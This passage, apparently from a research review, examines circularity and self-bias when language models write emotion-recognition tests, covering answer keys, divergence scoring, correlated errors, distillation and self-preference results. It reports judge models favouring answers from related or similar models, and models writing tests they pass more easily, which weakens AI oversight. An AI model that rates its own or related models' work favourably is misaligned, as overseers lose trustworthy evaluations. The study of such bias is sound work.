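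All nine models scored lower on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, in both languages. GPT-5's score dropped from 66.94% to 57.60% in Chinese and from 60.28% to 31.94% in English. The best score for hidden emotions in English was 38.33%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of this drop surely reflects the difficulty of inferring what people leave unsaid, but the test-taker also had to choose from 62 emotions and match the experts' label exactly. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The experts' label is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance". The experts' label implies restrained resistance and "grievance" implies hurt. That difference is real, but a reasonable reader could also choose "grievance". The low English scores are even harder to interpret, because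 the researchers chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese. To separate poor reading from a debatable label, one would need to know how often ordinary readers of each language choose the experts' label.

### Is the majority label enough?

There is a good case that the majority label is the only right answer available for a scenario that a model invented. Marta does not exist, so she has no actual feeling that the label could get wrong. Words like "sad" and "relieved" mean what people use them to mean, and if nearly everyone who reads about Marta calls her sad, it is hard to say how they could all be mistaken. Tak and Gratch add some practical reasons. Observers' labels are easier to standardise than personal reports and raise fewer privacy concerns. They also suit some uses better, such as a program that writes stories and has to predict how readers will interpret a character.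 They suit personal therapy less well, because the program has to identify what its user actually feels.

The main objection to an answer key set by majority vote is that it rewards the conventional reading. A reader who notices Marta's long breath and answers "relief" is marked wrong, just like someone who picked a wrong answer at random, while a model that has only learned that people who lose their jobs are sad is marked right. Tak and Gratch warn that relying on the average observer could over-generalise and perpetuate biases in how people see others.

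*AttuneBench* hints that a typical reading might more often miss the feelings of people with a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, the eleven models averaged 0.310 for participants who reported no diagnosis and 0.202 for those who reported one, and every model scored lower for the second group. But only five participants reported a diagnosis, so a few unusual individuals could account for much of the gap.

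A majority key also doesn't show how divided the readers were. "Sadness" is the key whether 95% of them chose it or only 40%. Disagreement is common, at least for text in which people express their own emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments in which three to five people labelled each comment with any of 28 categories. The labellers all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. Scenarios with four options should divide people less, but participants in Gandhi and colleagues' study still disagreed with the majority on roughly a third of the emotion items.

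When most readers agree on the emotion in an invented scenario, the majority label seems a fair answer key. When readers are split, a minority answer is marked wrong more because of the scoring rule than because the test-taker misread the emotion.

### Scoring against everyone's answers

One remedy is to keep all the readers' answers and compare their distribution with the model's. Suppose again that readers split 60/20/20 between sadness, relief and resignation. Model A answers "sadness" every time. Model B, over many attempts, answers "sadness" 45% of the time, "relief" 35% and "resignation" 20%. If the score compares each model's most common answer with the majority label, both models are marked right.

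A common way to compare distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is the human distribution, *q* is the model's and *m* is the average of the two, then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Model A gets 0.24 and model B gets 0.02, so B is much closer to the readers. This method gives credit for knowing that some people would think Marta was relieved.

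Gandhi and colleagues made a similar comparison, using 20 answers per item from each model. The models came closer to the human distributions than an equal split across the options did. This is an easy test, since any model that usually picks a popular answer should pass it.

Inoshita and colleagues made a more demanding comparison on 2,000 of the Reddit comments, collecting 40 answers per comment from each of four models. The average divergence was between 0.453 and 0.587. A much smaller model that other developers had trained on GoEmotions did better, at 0.299. The four models were also only slightly more uncertain where people disagreed more. The correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.471 for the small model.

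The four models often missed the label even when all the annotators had chosen the same one. On those comments, their divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, against 0.10 for the small model, so the overall figures do not mainly show a failure to capture disagreement. The four models may not have learned how these annotators used the 28 categories. The sample also contained far more comments with complete disagreement than the full collection (25% against 6.3%), which raises the averages.

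Another problem, which Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge, is that people disagree because they have different experiences and interpret situations differently, while a model's answers vary only because of the randomness in how it picks words. A model could therefore match the human percentages without representing any of the reasons behind them. *CAREBench* (2026) found that models were barely better than chance at reproducing which appraisals people disagree about most, and that asking the models to adopt different personas helped little.

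The human distribution also has to be accurate, which takes many readers. If the true split for Marta is 60/20/20, three readers will all give the same answer 23% of the time, making the scenario look unambiguous. At least two of the three will choose the same minority answer 21% of the time, and then even the majority label will be wrong. With twenty readers, that kind of mistake is rare.

Inoshita shows how much small panels matter. GoEmotions has about 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated lowest possible error against a randomly chosen annotator ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. Some of the disagreement also comes from carelessness, and a distribution includes careless labels as if they were legitimate readings. After allowing for these problems, Inoshita concludes that at least about 33% of one emotion classifier's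 errors were unavoidable because people disagreed about the answers.

Language models agree with one another far more than they agree with people, so replacing twenty readers per scenario with a panel of models would save money but could produce wrong labels. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models from different developers and three people labelled the same passages. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of the passages, but their majority label matched the people's majority label on only 58.1%. When all three models agreed, their label matched the people's 65.8% of the time, so about a third of the unanimous labels would be wrong if the people's majority label were the right answer.

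## What circularity is, and when another model is independent enough

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a scenario about surprise, and it writes this (an invented example):

> Joran comes home to his flat and finds the lights on and a stranger's coat on the hook.

The answer in the key is "surprise", but most readers would probably say that Joran is afraid. A tested model gains a point if it shares the writer model's habit and loses one if it answers "fear", so neither result reflects how well it recognises emotions.

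A score is circular to the extent that it depends on what the writer model and the tested model share, and not only on the ability the test is supposed to measure. The circular part is the amount the score would change if the writer model were replaced with one that is equally good at writing scenarios and answer keys but has no special resemblance to the tested model. Nobody can make this swap perfectly, because two models always differ in other ways too.

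*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a bias in judge models by the same kind of comparison, between a related judge and an unrelated one of similar ability. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) instead defines circularity by its cause, shared architecture or training data. The effect is a better guide than the cause for emotion tests, because two models from one developer may disagree about Joran, and two with no known connection may both answer "surprise".

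### What is easy to confuse with circularity

Circularity and contamination are different problems. Even if the Joran scenario were newly written, so that no model had seen it, the score could still be circular. Writing new scenarios with a model therefore avoids contamination but can introduce circularity.

Either problem can also make the other harder to detect. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on well-known tests written by people. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests. A statistical check suggested that these models had seen the human-written tests in training, which made their results on the new tests look poor by comparison. The same could happen with an emotion test that uses the STEU as its human-written comparison, because the STEU's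 answers are online.

A judge model may also favour text that it wrote itself. This bias does not arise in a multiple-choice test, because a simple program can compare the chosen letter with the key, but the score can still be circular if a model set the key. A judge model can also favour its own answers when people wrote the whole test.

Finally, two models can agree because both are right. If the writer model's key for the Alfonso item is "relief" and the tested model answers "relief", nothing has gone wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of items. They therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

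κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 70% of five-option items and are independent, both are right on 49% of the items and both are wrong on 9%. They pick the same one of the four wrong options on a quarter of that 9%, or about 2% of all items, so the expected agreement is 51%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.59, where 0 means no more agreement than expected under independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives the options.

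### The argument and the objections to it

The case for worrying about circularity has four steps:

1. The writer model's habits shape the scenario and the key.
2. The tested model shares some of these habits.
3. Shared habits make the tested model's answers match the key more often.
4. The score therefore overstates the tested model's ability.

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by having people set the answer key, as in CHIARO and in Gandhi and colleagues' study, though the writer model still chooses the topics and wording. In mathematics and language understanding, Yuan and colleagues found that familiar topics and style helped models on their own tests much less than wrong answer keys did. But many emotion tests take the emotion each scenario was meant to convey as the correct answer, or let the writer model choose the answer, so the model's habits also affect the answer key.

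The claim that other models share these habits is more open to dispute. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote tests and ten models answered them. Some items tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. This is the closest any such comparison comes to emotion recognition. Models tended to do better on tests written by their own family (models from the same developer), but the difference was usually modest and not always in their favor.

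This is good evidence against a large family effect, with two limits. First, before comparing results, Zheng and colleagues removed about 11% of the items, including ones that an automatic check flagged as having a wrong key. Shared habits matter most when the key is wrong. Second, they compared a model's results on its own family's tests with its results on other families' tests. A habit shared by all the families would raise both results, so this comparison would not detect it.

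The third step can be proved, at least when a model answers questions that it has keyed itself. Suppose model A answers "surprise" to the Joran scenario 70% of the time and "fear" 30% of the time, and model B does the reverse. If each model sets the answer key in one attempt and answers in another, it matches its own key 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and the other model's key 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

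Yuan and colleagues prove the general version. Let *pᵢ*(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and let there be *T* models. Take the average rate at which models match their own keys, and subtract the average over all pairings of a model that sets the key and a model that answers. The result is

(1 / 2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ*ᵧ* [*pᵢ*(*y*) − *pⱼ*(*y*)]².

This is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Because the right answer does not appear in it, the advantage does not depend on being correct. But the result holds only on average. A model that answers "surprise" 60% of the time and "fear" 40% of the time will match its own key 52% of the time, but it will match 60% of the time if the key comes from a model that always answers "surprise".

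The proof also assumes that the model sets the key by answering the question. In the emotion-word method, the researchers instead supply a label, such as "surprise", and the model writes a scenario to fit it. A model that wrote the Joran scenario might well answer "fear" if given the text without the label, and would then lose a point on its own test. Circularity should therefore be weaker with intended labels than with keys that the model chose by reading the scenario. It does not disappear, because a model that tends to write a certain scene for an emotion probably also tends to read that emotion in the scene.

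One objection to the conclusion that the score overstates ability is that the answers models agree on are mostly correct. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of emotional words and images correlated closely with people's, at 0.9 or higher in many cases. If the writer model's answer keys are usually right, a model that matches them is usually getting points for correct answers.

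*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which describes a set of engineering questions with model-written reference answers, offers another reply. It argues that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so do not change their ranking. Both replies depend on how a wrong answer in the key affects a score, which can be calculated.

### What a wrong key does to a score

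Assume that every item has one right answer, such as an emotion that nearly all readers choose. A tested model earns a point in two situations: it gives the right answer and the key is right, or it gives a wrong answer and the key contains the same mistake. Its true score also has two parts: the items where it is right and the key is right, and the items where it is right and the key is wrong. The items where both are right appear in each total, so they cancel, which leaves

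measured score − true score = share of items where the model repeats the key's error − share where the model is right and the key is wrong.

A hypothetical test has 100 five-option items, and its answer key is wrong on 15 of them. Two models each give the truly correct answer on 70 items. The first is related to the writer model. On the 15 miskeyed items, it repeats the key's error 12 times and answers correctly 3 times. The second model makes its errors independently of the key. It answers 70% of the miskeyed items correctly, or 10.5 on average. On the other 4.5, it picks the same wrong option as the key about a quarter of the time.

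| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the key is right | 67 | 59.5 |
| Repeats the key's error | 12 | 1.1 |
| **Measured score** | **79** | **about 61** |
| Right, but the key is wrong | 3 | 10.5 |
| **True score** | **70** | **70** |

Two equally able models score 18 points apart on the test because errors in the answer key raise the related model's score by 9 points and lower the unrelated model's by a little over 9. Such errors affect all models equally only if every model repeats them at the same rate.

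A related model does not always score above its true accuracy. If the related model had repeated only 5 of the wrong keys and correctly answered 8 of the items with wrong keys, it would have scored 67, below its true 70. It would still have scored higher than the unrelated model, so the comparison would have been unfair even though neither score was too high.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this calculation with real models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. They treated one model's answers as the key, scored other models against it, and compared the results with the true scores. Each key raised the scores of models less accurate than the model that supplied it, often most for models from the same developer, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

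The formula explains both results. A weak model is seldom right where the answer key is wrong, so it loses few points on those items and can gain some by making the same mistakes as the key. A strong model is often right on those items and loses a point each time. If the same holds for emotion, an old model is a poor choice for writing tests of new ones, because the better a new model recognizes emotions, the more of its correct answers the test will mark wrong.

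### Models from the same developer

Anyone who accepts this argument will want the writer model and the tested model to be different, and will need to know how different they have to be. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how a bias changes as two models become more distantly related, but they studied judge models and general requests, not emotion tests.

They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each write answers to the same 30,000 requests. They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged which copy, or "student", gave better answers to new questions. If the judges were fair, they should have agreed about how often each student won.

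Instead, each judge favoured the student that had learned from its own answers. The researchers took the share of wins that a student received from its related judge, and calculated by what percentage this exceeded the average from the two judges. They then averaged the result over both students. A score of 23.6%, for example, could mean that each student won 62% of the time with its related judge and 38% with the other. They repeated the experiment with more distant relationships:

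| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias shrinks as the models become less closely related, but these figures come from one pair of model families. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Meta's Llama 3.3, the score for identical models was −0.1%, or no bias. So a close relationship does not guarantee a bias, and we can't reliably predict its size in other model families from these percentages.

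Two other findings matter more for emotion tests. The judges recognised their own students' answers at roughly chance level, but a small program trained to tell the three kinds of student apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students had picked up habits of style and format that influenced the judges, even though the judges could not identify where those habits came from. The bias was also smallest on mathematical questions and larger on questions with several acceptable answers, such as writing tasks. Questions about naming an emotion often have several acceptable answers too, so it would be unwise to expect less of this bias on them than on mathematical questions.

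Goel and colleagues found a similar preference without training any students. They had nine judge models mark free-text answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

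### Training on another company's model

Models from different developers can still be closely related, because developers train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model writes answers or demonstrates tasks, and a developer uses these to train a "student" model. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and produced 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese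 for smaller Qwen models.

People disagree about how much distillation has improved Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. But a model could inherit its teacher's habits with emotion words even if it gained little capability. Li, Sun and colleagues varied the share of a student model's training data that came from the related model, and found that the bias grew with that share and had no clear threshold below which it vanished.

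This evidence makes testing Qwen on scenarios written by GPT-4o a weaker safeguard against circularity than it sounds, though it doesn't show that any particular Qwen model has learned how GPT-4o portrays surprise. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders also can't easily tell whether Qwen 3.6 Plus, the runner-up on CHIARO, is related to GPT-5.2, which wrote the scenarios.

### Errors that models share without a known connection

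Even models with no known connection make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one public set of results, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

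Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to this agreement in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for chance agreement and comparing only models from different developers.

More recent work supports this in other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models all failed on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs would predict, even with only one model per provider. There were few such questions, 16 of 480 in one set and 6 of 200 in another.

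A few studies found no family effect. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and at 0.59 between attempts by different models, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Removing items with suspect answers in the answer key barely changed the models' shared errors, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of those errors.

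One plausible reason that different models make the same mistakes is that developers train them on much of the same public web text. Another is that some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, people as well as models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement on wrong answers depends on the number of options and on how strongly the wrong ones attract models in general. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many of these errors to an attractive wrong option.

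A model that repeats an error in the answer key gains the point, whatever the reason for the match. But if the correct emotion is defined as the one most people choose, an answer that most people choose cannot be an error. The errors that matter are therefore the ones that models tend to make and most people do not.

Agreement between two models' wrong answers is an incomplete measure of the risk of circular results. A researcher also needs to know how often the tested model is right where the writer model is wrong. Suppose the unrelated model in the example above chose the key's wrong option 60% of the time when it was wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' first set, instead of 25%. Its score would rise only from about 61 to about 62, because it would still give the right answer on most of the badly keyed items. The related model gains so much mainly because it is wrong on the same items as the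 key.

### Shared errors about emotions

The evidence about emotion is more limited, and most of it concerns emotions that people express in text, not ones that a reader infers from a situation. It does suggest that models from different companies share some tendencies. In Inoshita and colleagues' study of Reddit comments, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used the label "disapproval" more often than people did, by 18, 16 and 27 percentage points respectively. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B used it only 2 points more often.

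If the OpenAI model had set the answer key for those comments, the Anthropic and Meta models would probably have scored higher for choosing disapproval where people did not, and the Qwen model would have scored lower. However, two models can have similar biases for one label and different biases for another. The OpenAI and Meta models chose "neutral" less often than people did, by 12 and 14 points, and the Qwen model chose it 16 points more often.

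*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness shared by models from several developers. When asked for the emotion in each line of dialogue from sources such as the television series *Friends*, all the models were poor at recognising fear and disgust. On one set of dialogues, they often labelled disgust as anger or neutral.

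Some of the errors the models share may be reasonable readings that the original label excluded, rather than signs of a shared blind spot. When four people relabelled a sample of the lines, at least four of the five labels (theirs and the original) agreed in only 35% of cases, and fear and disgust were among the emotions that divided people most. Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many of the apparent errors come from ambiguous lines.

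Models seem to agree with one another too often for a sound test. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, they generally agreed with one another more than human readers did. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* found that models from three developers were more likely to match people when all three models agreed, so some of their agreement reflects good reading. But all three can still agree on a wrong label, and if one of them had supplied the answer key, the other two would have confirmed its mistake.

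### When a different model is independent enough

Eigler and colleagues consider circularity a critical problem mainly when the same model generates the test data and judges the answers. This is reasonable for their own study. They had language models damage good translations, summaries and answers to a specified degree, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, then checked whether automatic scoring methods gave the more damaged texts lower scores. Many of those methods only count overlapping words or characters, so they have little in common with the model that did the damage. The researchers also set the intended order of the texts in their instructions.

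Li, Walden and colleagues (2026) use language models to write the questions and answers against which other systems' reports are graded. In *DoGMaTiQ*, they warn that circularity can arise unintentionally, through a shared underlying model or even just a similar prompt. This could easily happen in emotion research. One team might use GPT-4o to write test scenarios about embarrassment, and another might use it to write training examples for a chatbot. If both prompts ask for an everyday situation described without naming the emotion, the chatbot will have been trained on examples very similar to the test scenarios.

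*DoGMaTiQ* also gives some support for using a different model. Its method resisted an existing probe for circularity when the researchers tied every answer to a source document and used models from different families (Claude and Llama). An emotion test can copy only the second precaution, because a scenario about an invented person has no source document to establish what that person feels. The study does not show that using different model families is enough by itself.

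The evidence favours the broader view, though using the same model twice is still the worst case. On the estimation questions, changing to a different model reduced the correlation between errors from 0.91 to 0.59, a worthwhile improvement but still far from independence. The checks used to defend model-written keys can also miss errors that all strong models share. *ERI*, for instance, looked for questions on which small models outscored leading ones, which would suggest that the small models were repeating a false reference answer. Fewer than 0.1% of questions fit this pattern, but the check would miss a false answer that the leading models also repeat, because they would score well too.

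How much independence a test needs depends on how accurate its key is. By the formula, wrong keys can raise or lower a model's score by no more than the share of keys that are wrong. They can change the gap between two models by at most twice that share, which happens if one model repeats every wrong key and the other answers all those items correctly. If 2% of keys are wrong, even an exact copy of the writer model can gain only 2 points from them, and they cannot fully explain a ten-point lead. The rest of the lead could still be circular, for instance if the writer model mostly invents situations that are easy for related models.

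Suppose GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios and the answer key for an emotion test, and GPT-5.5 beat an unrelated model on it by ten points. Errors in the key could explain the whole lead only if at least 5% of the keyed answers were wrong, or about 8% at the rates in the worked example. An error rate that high is plausible for a key nobody has checked. ChatGPT-4 missed 28% of the STEU items before Schlegel and colleagues had it write new ones, although a model probably makes fewer mistakes about situations it invented.

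## How large the advantage is when it has been measured

If a model scores 85% on a test it wrote and 75% on a test that people wrote, some or all of the gap may exist because its own test is easier. Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a test because it wrote that test. To measure it, researchers have to separate it from the test's difficulty and the model's ability, usually by having several models write tests and then giving every test to every model.

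No published study appears to have measured this advantage with emotion items. The existing measurements come from mathematics, language understanding, translation, software and web search, and they give only a rough idea of what to expect for emotion.

### Seven models that took one another's tests

Yuan and colleagues used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To adjust for how difficult each test was, they divided a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They calculated this ratio for the model's own test and for a well-known test made by people, then subtracted the second ratio from the first.

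Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, so its ratio is 1.10. On the human-made test, it scores 60% and the reference models also average 60%, so its ratio is 1.00. Its self-bias is 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are differences between ratios, which can be roughly converted to percentage points by multiplying by the reference models' average score. If that average is 70%, the advantage is about 7 points in mathematics and 4 in language understanding.

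Contamination complicates the comparison with human-made tests. The statistical check suggested contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, including GPT-4o. Their self-bias therefore looks smaller than it is, and the other models' looks larger. The averages should be less affected. Yuan and colleagues describe the same seven models as the reference group in this experiment. If so, the models' ratios on any one test always average exactly 1, so contamination changes the individual figures but not the average.

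The size of the bias also depends on how the models write the tests. In a second experiment, with nine more reference models, the average bias was 0.121 for mathematics, 0.080 for language understanding and 0.110 for commonsense reasoning. With a simpler method of generating questions, the averages were 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109. The full range, 0.058 to 0.143, corresponds to 4 to 10 percentage points if the reference models average 70%.

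### Most of the advantage comes from the key

Yuan and colleagues then tried to find out which part of a model-written test causes the bias. They changed one part at a time:

- **Style:** the model reworded human-made questions, and the human key stayed the same.
- **Subject matter:** the model wrote the questions, but someone else reworded them and set the key.
- **Wrong keys:** the model set the key for human-made questions.

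| Source of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Subject matter | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the whole (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). This may be because a model makes more mistakes on other people's difficult questions than on its own, so the experiment with human-made questions exaggerates the effect of wrong answer keys. Even so, wrong keys clearly have the largest effect of the three.

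The "someone else" in the subject-matter experiment should have been a person, but that would have taken an enormous amount of work, so the experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking, the subject-matter figure includes a little of the wrong-key effect. The wrong-key figure doesn't have this problem, because it is based on a comparison with the original human keys.

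o3-mini marked an average of 87.7% of the answer keys in the model-written mathematics tests as correct, ranging from 81.9% for tests written by Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for those written by QwQ-32B. Wrong keys could therefore add at most about 12 points, which is more than enough to account for an average advantage of around 7 points.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

Translation has no single correct answer, so a translation test needs a judge to rate each answer. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025, since revised), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used translation tests to compare the bias from writing a test with the bias from judging the answers.

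Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English. In one version of the experiment, a separate program that estimates translation quality scored the translations. In another, the model that had written the texts also scored the translations from 1 to 6.

Different judges use a scale differently, so the researchers turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks when the same model wrote the texts and judged the translations:

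| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude did so by a wide margin but came last on both of the other tests.

A model's bias is its average rank on its own test minus the average of its ranks on the other two. For Claude, this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550, and the minus sign means that it did better on its own test. Xu and colleagues also measured the bias from judging alone, using texts that people had written:

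| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote and judged the texts than when they only wrote them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. That seems right for Claude, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only judged than when they did both. The judging-only experiment used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but judging seems to have contributed more than writing for every model.

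This fits the results in mathematics. A model that judges answers and a model that writes the answer key both determine which answers count as good. In both studies, this accounted for most of the bias, and the choice of material accounted for less.

The measure probably overstates the bias somewhat, because it uses the other two models' tests as the standard and those tests are biased too. When Gemini's test moves Gemini up, for example, it can push Claude down, which makes Claude's rank on its own test look more inflated by comparison.

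### Why a model might do better on its own texts

Xu and colleagues think that a model with a weak grasp of a language falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it then handles better than other models do. They measured how many short strings of characters the models' texts shared. Each model's texts had more in common with one another, even across topics, than with the other models' texts.

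Some of the texts had broken down into repetition. About 22% of Gemini's and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the same word dozens of times. When Gemini translated this text, it dropped the repetition and produced a normal sentence.

There is only modest evidence that this helped Gemini much. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, the repetition survived in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. In Aymara, it survived in 90% of Gemini's and 94% of the others'. There were only 89 such texts across the two languages. Repetition also can't explain Claude's large bias when it did both jobs, because none of Claude's texts broke down into repetition. A comparison of subsets gives better support for the general explanation, because the bias from writing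 was smaller for all three models when the texts were more varied.

A model that has to supply an answer also appears to avoid material for which it has no good answer, and this second cause may matter more for emotion tests. When Xu and colleagues asked models for a text together with a reference translation, the models wrote texts that were easier to translate. The effect was largest for Gemini's Bemba texts, whose average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A model that writes a scenario and its answer key may likewise avoid situations whose emotional meaning it cannot interpret clearly. The test would then contain few situations that the model, and perhaps related models, would get wrong.

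### Does the bias appear in English?

Most emotion tests are in English, which leading models write very well. When the models in the translation study wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. The models' English texts were about equally varied, so no model's texts had an obvious distinguishing feature. Gemini also showed no bias on its Kurdish texts, perhaps because it was trained on more Kurdish than Bemba, Aymara or Luo.

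The bias is hard to measure when every model does well. In translations from Chinese into English, all the average scores were between 5.5 and 6 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but by no more than 0.05 points. An emotion test on which every leading model scores 95% would have the same problem, because a model related to the one that wrote the test could gain at most 5 percentage points.

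In another experiment, the models wrote open-ended questions for a chatbot and then judged the answers. This task is closer to an emotion test than translating Bemba is. In English, the bias was close to zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), but it was −0.205 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as that model's −0.218 in Bemba. Xu and colleagues' description of the English bias as near zero is therefore true of only two of the three models.

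### Strong models testing weaker ones

Model-written tests are easiest to justify when a leading model writes them for much weaker models. The leading model isn't being ranked, so it can't rank itself first. It probably makes fewer mistakes in the answer key than the tested models would. And if the tested models differ a lot, a modest bias won't change their ranking.

Xu and colleagues found support for this in Bemba. They had the three leading models test three open models, whose developers let anyone download them:

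| Tested model | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.125 | 1.110 | 1.160 |
| Mistral Large | 1.675 | 1.623 | 1.630 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.335 | 2.558 | 2.285 |

The models came in the same order on all three tests, with similar average ranks except for Qwen3. It came last on every test, but its average rank was about 0.25 worse on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two.

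This is good evidence that researchers can use a leading model to rank weaker models. If one small model scores 40% on an emotion test written by a leading model and another scores 70%, self-bias probably doesn't explain the gap. The agreement between the three tests is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because leading models share many errors.

The argument doesn't apply to a weak model trained on the writer model's outputs, because it may have picked up the writer's habits. It also doesn't help with comparisons between leading models with similar scores, which attract the most interest. The top two models on CHIARO, for example, were 0.4 points apart.

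### Studies that found little or no advantage

Several studies published in 2026 found average advantages close to zero. These findings seem to contradict the results in mathematics and translation, but in most of the studies the researchers had removed the main cause of the bias or selected items in a way that hid it.

Zheng and colleagues found only modest family effects overall. Their most detailed figures are for computer science in English, where eight model families both wrote and answered the questions. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. The average difference across the eight families was −0.6 points.

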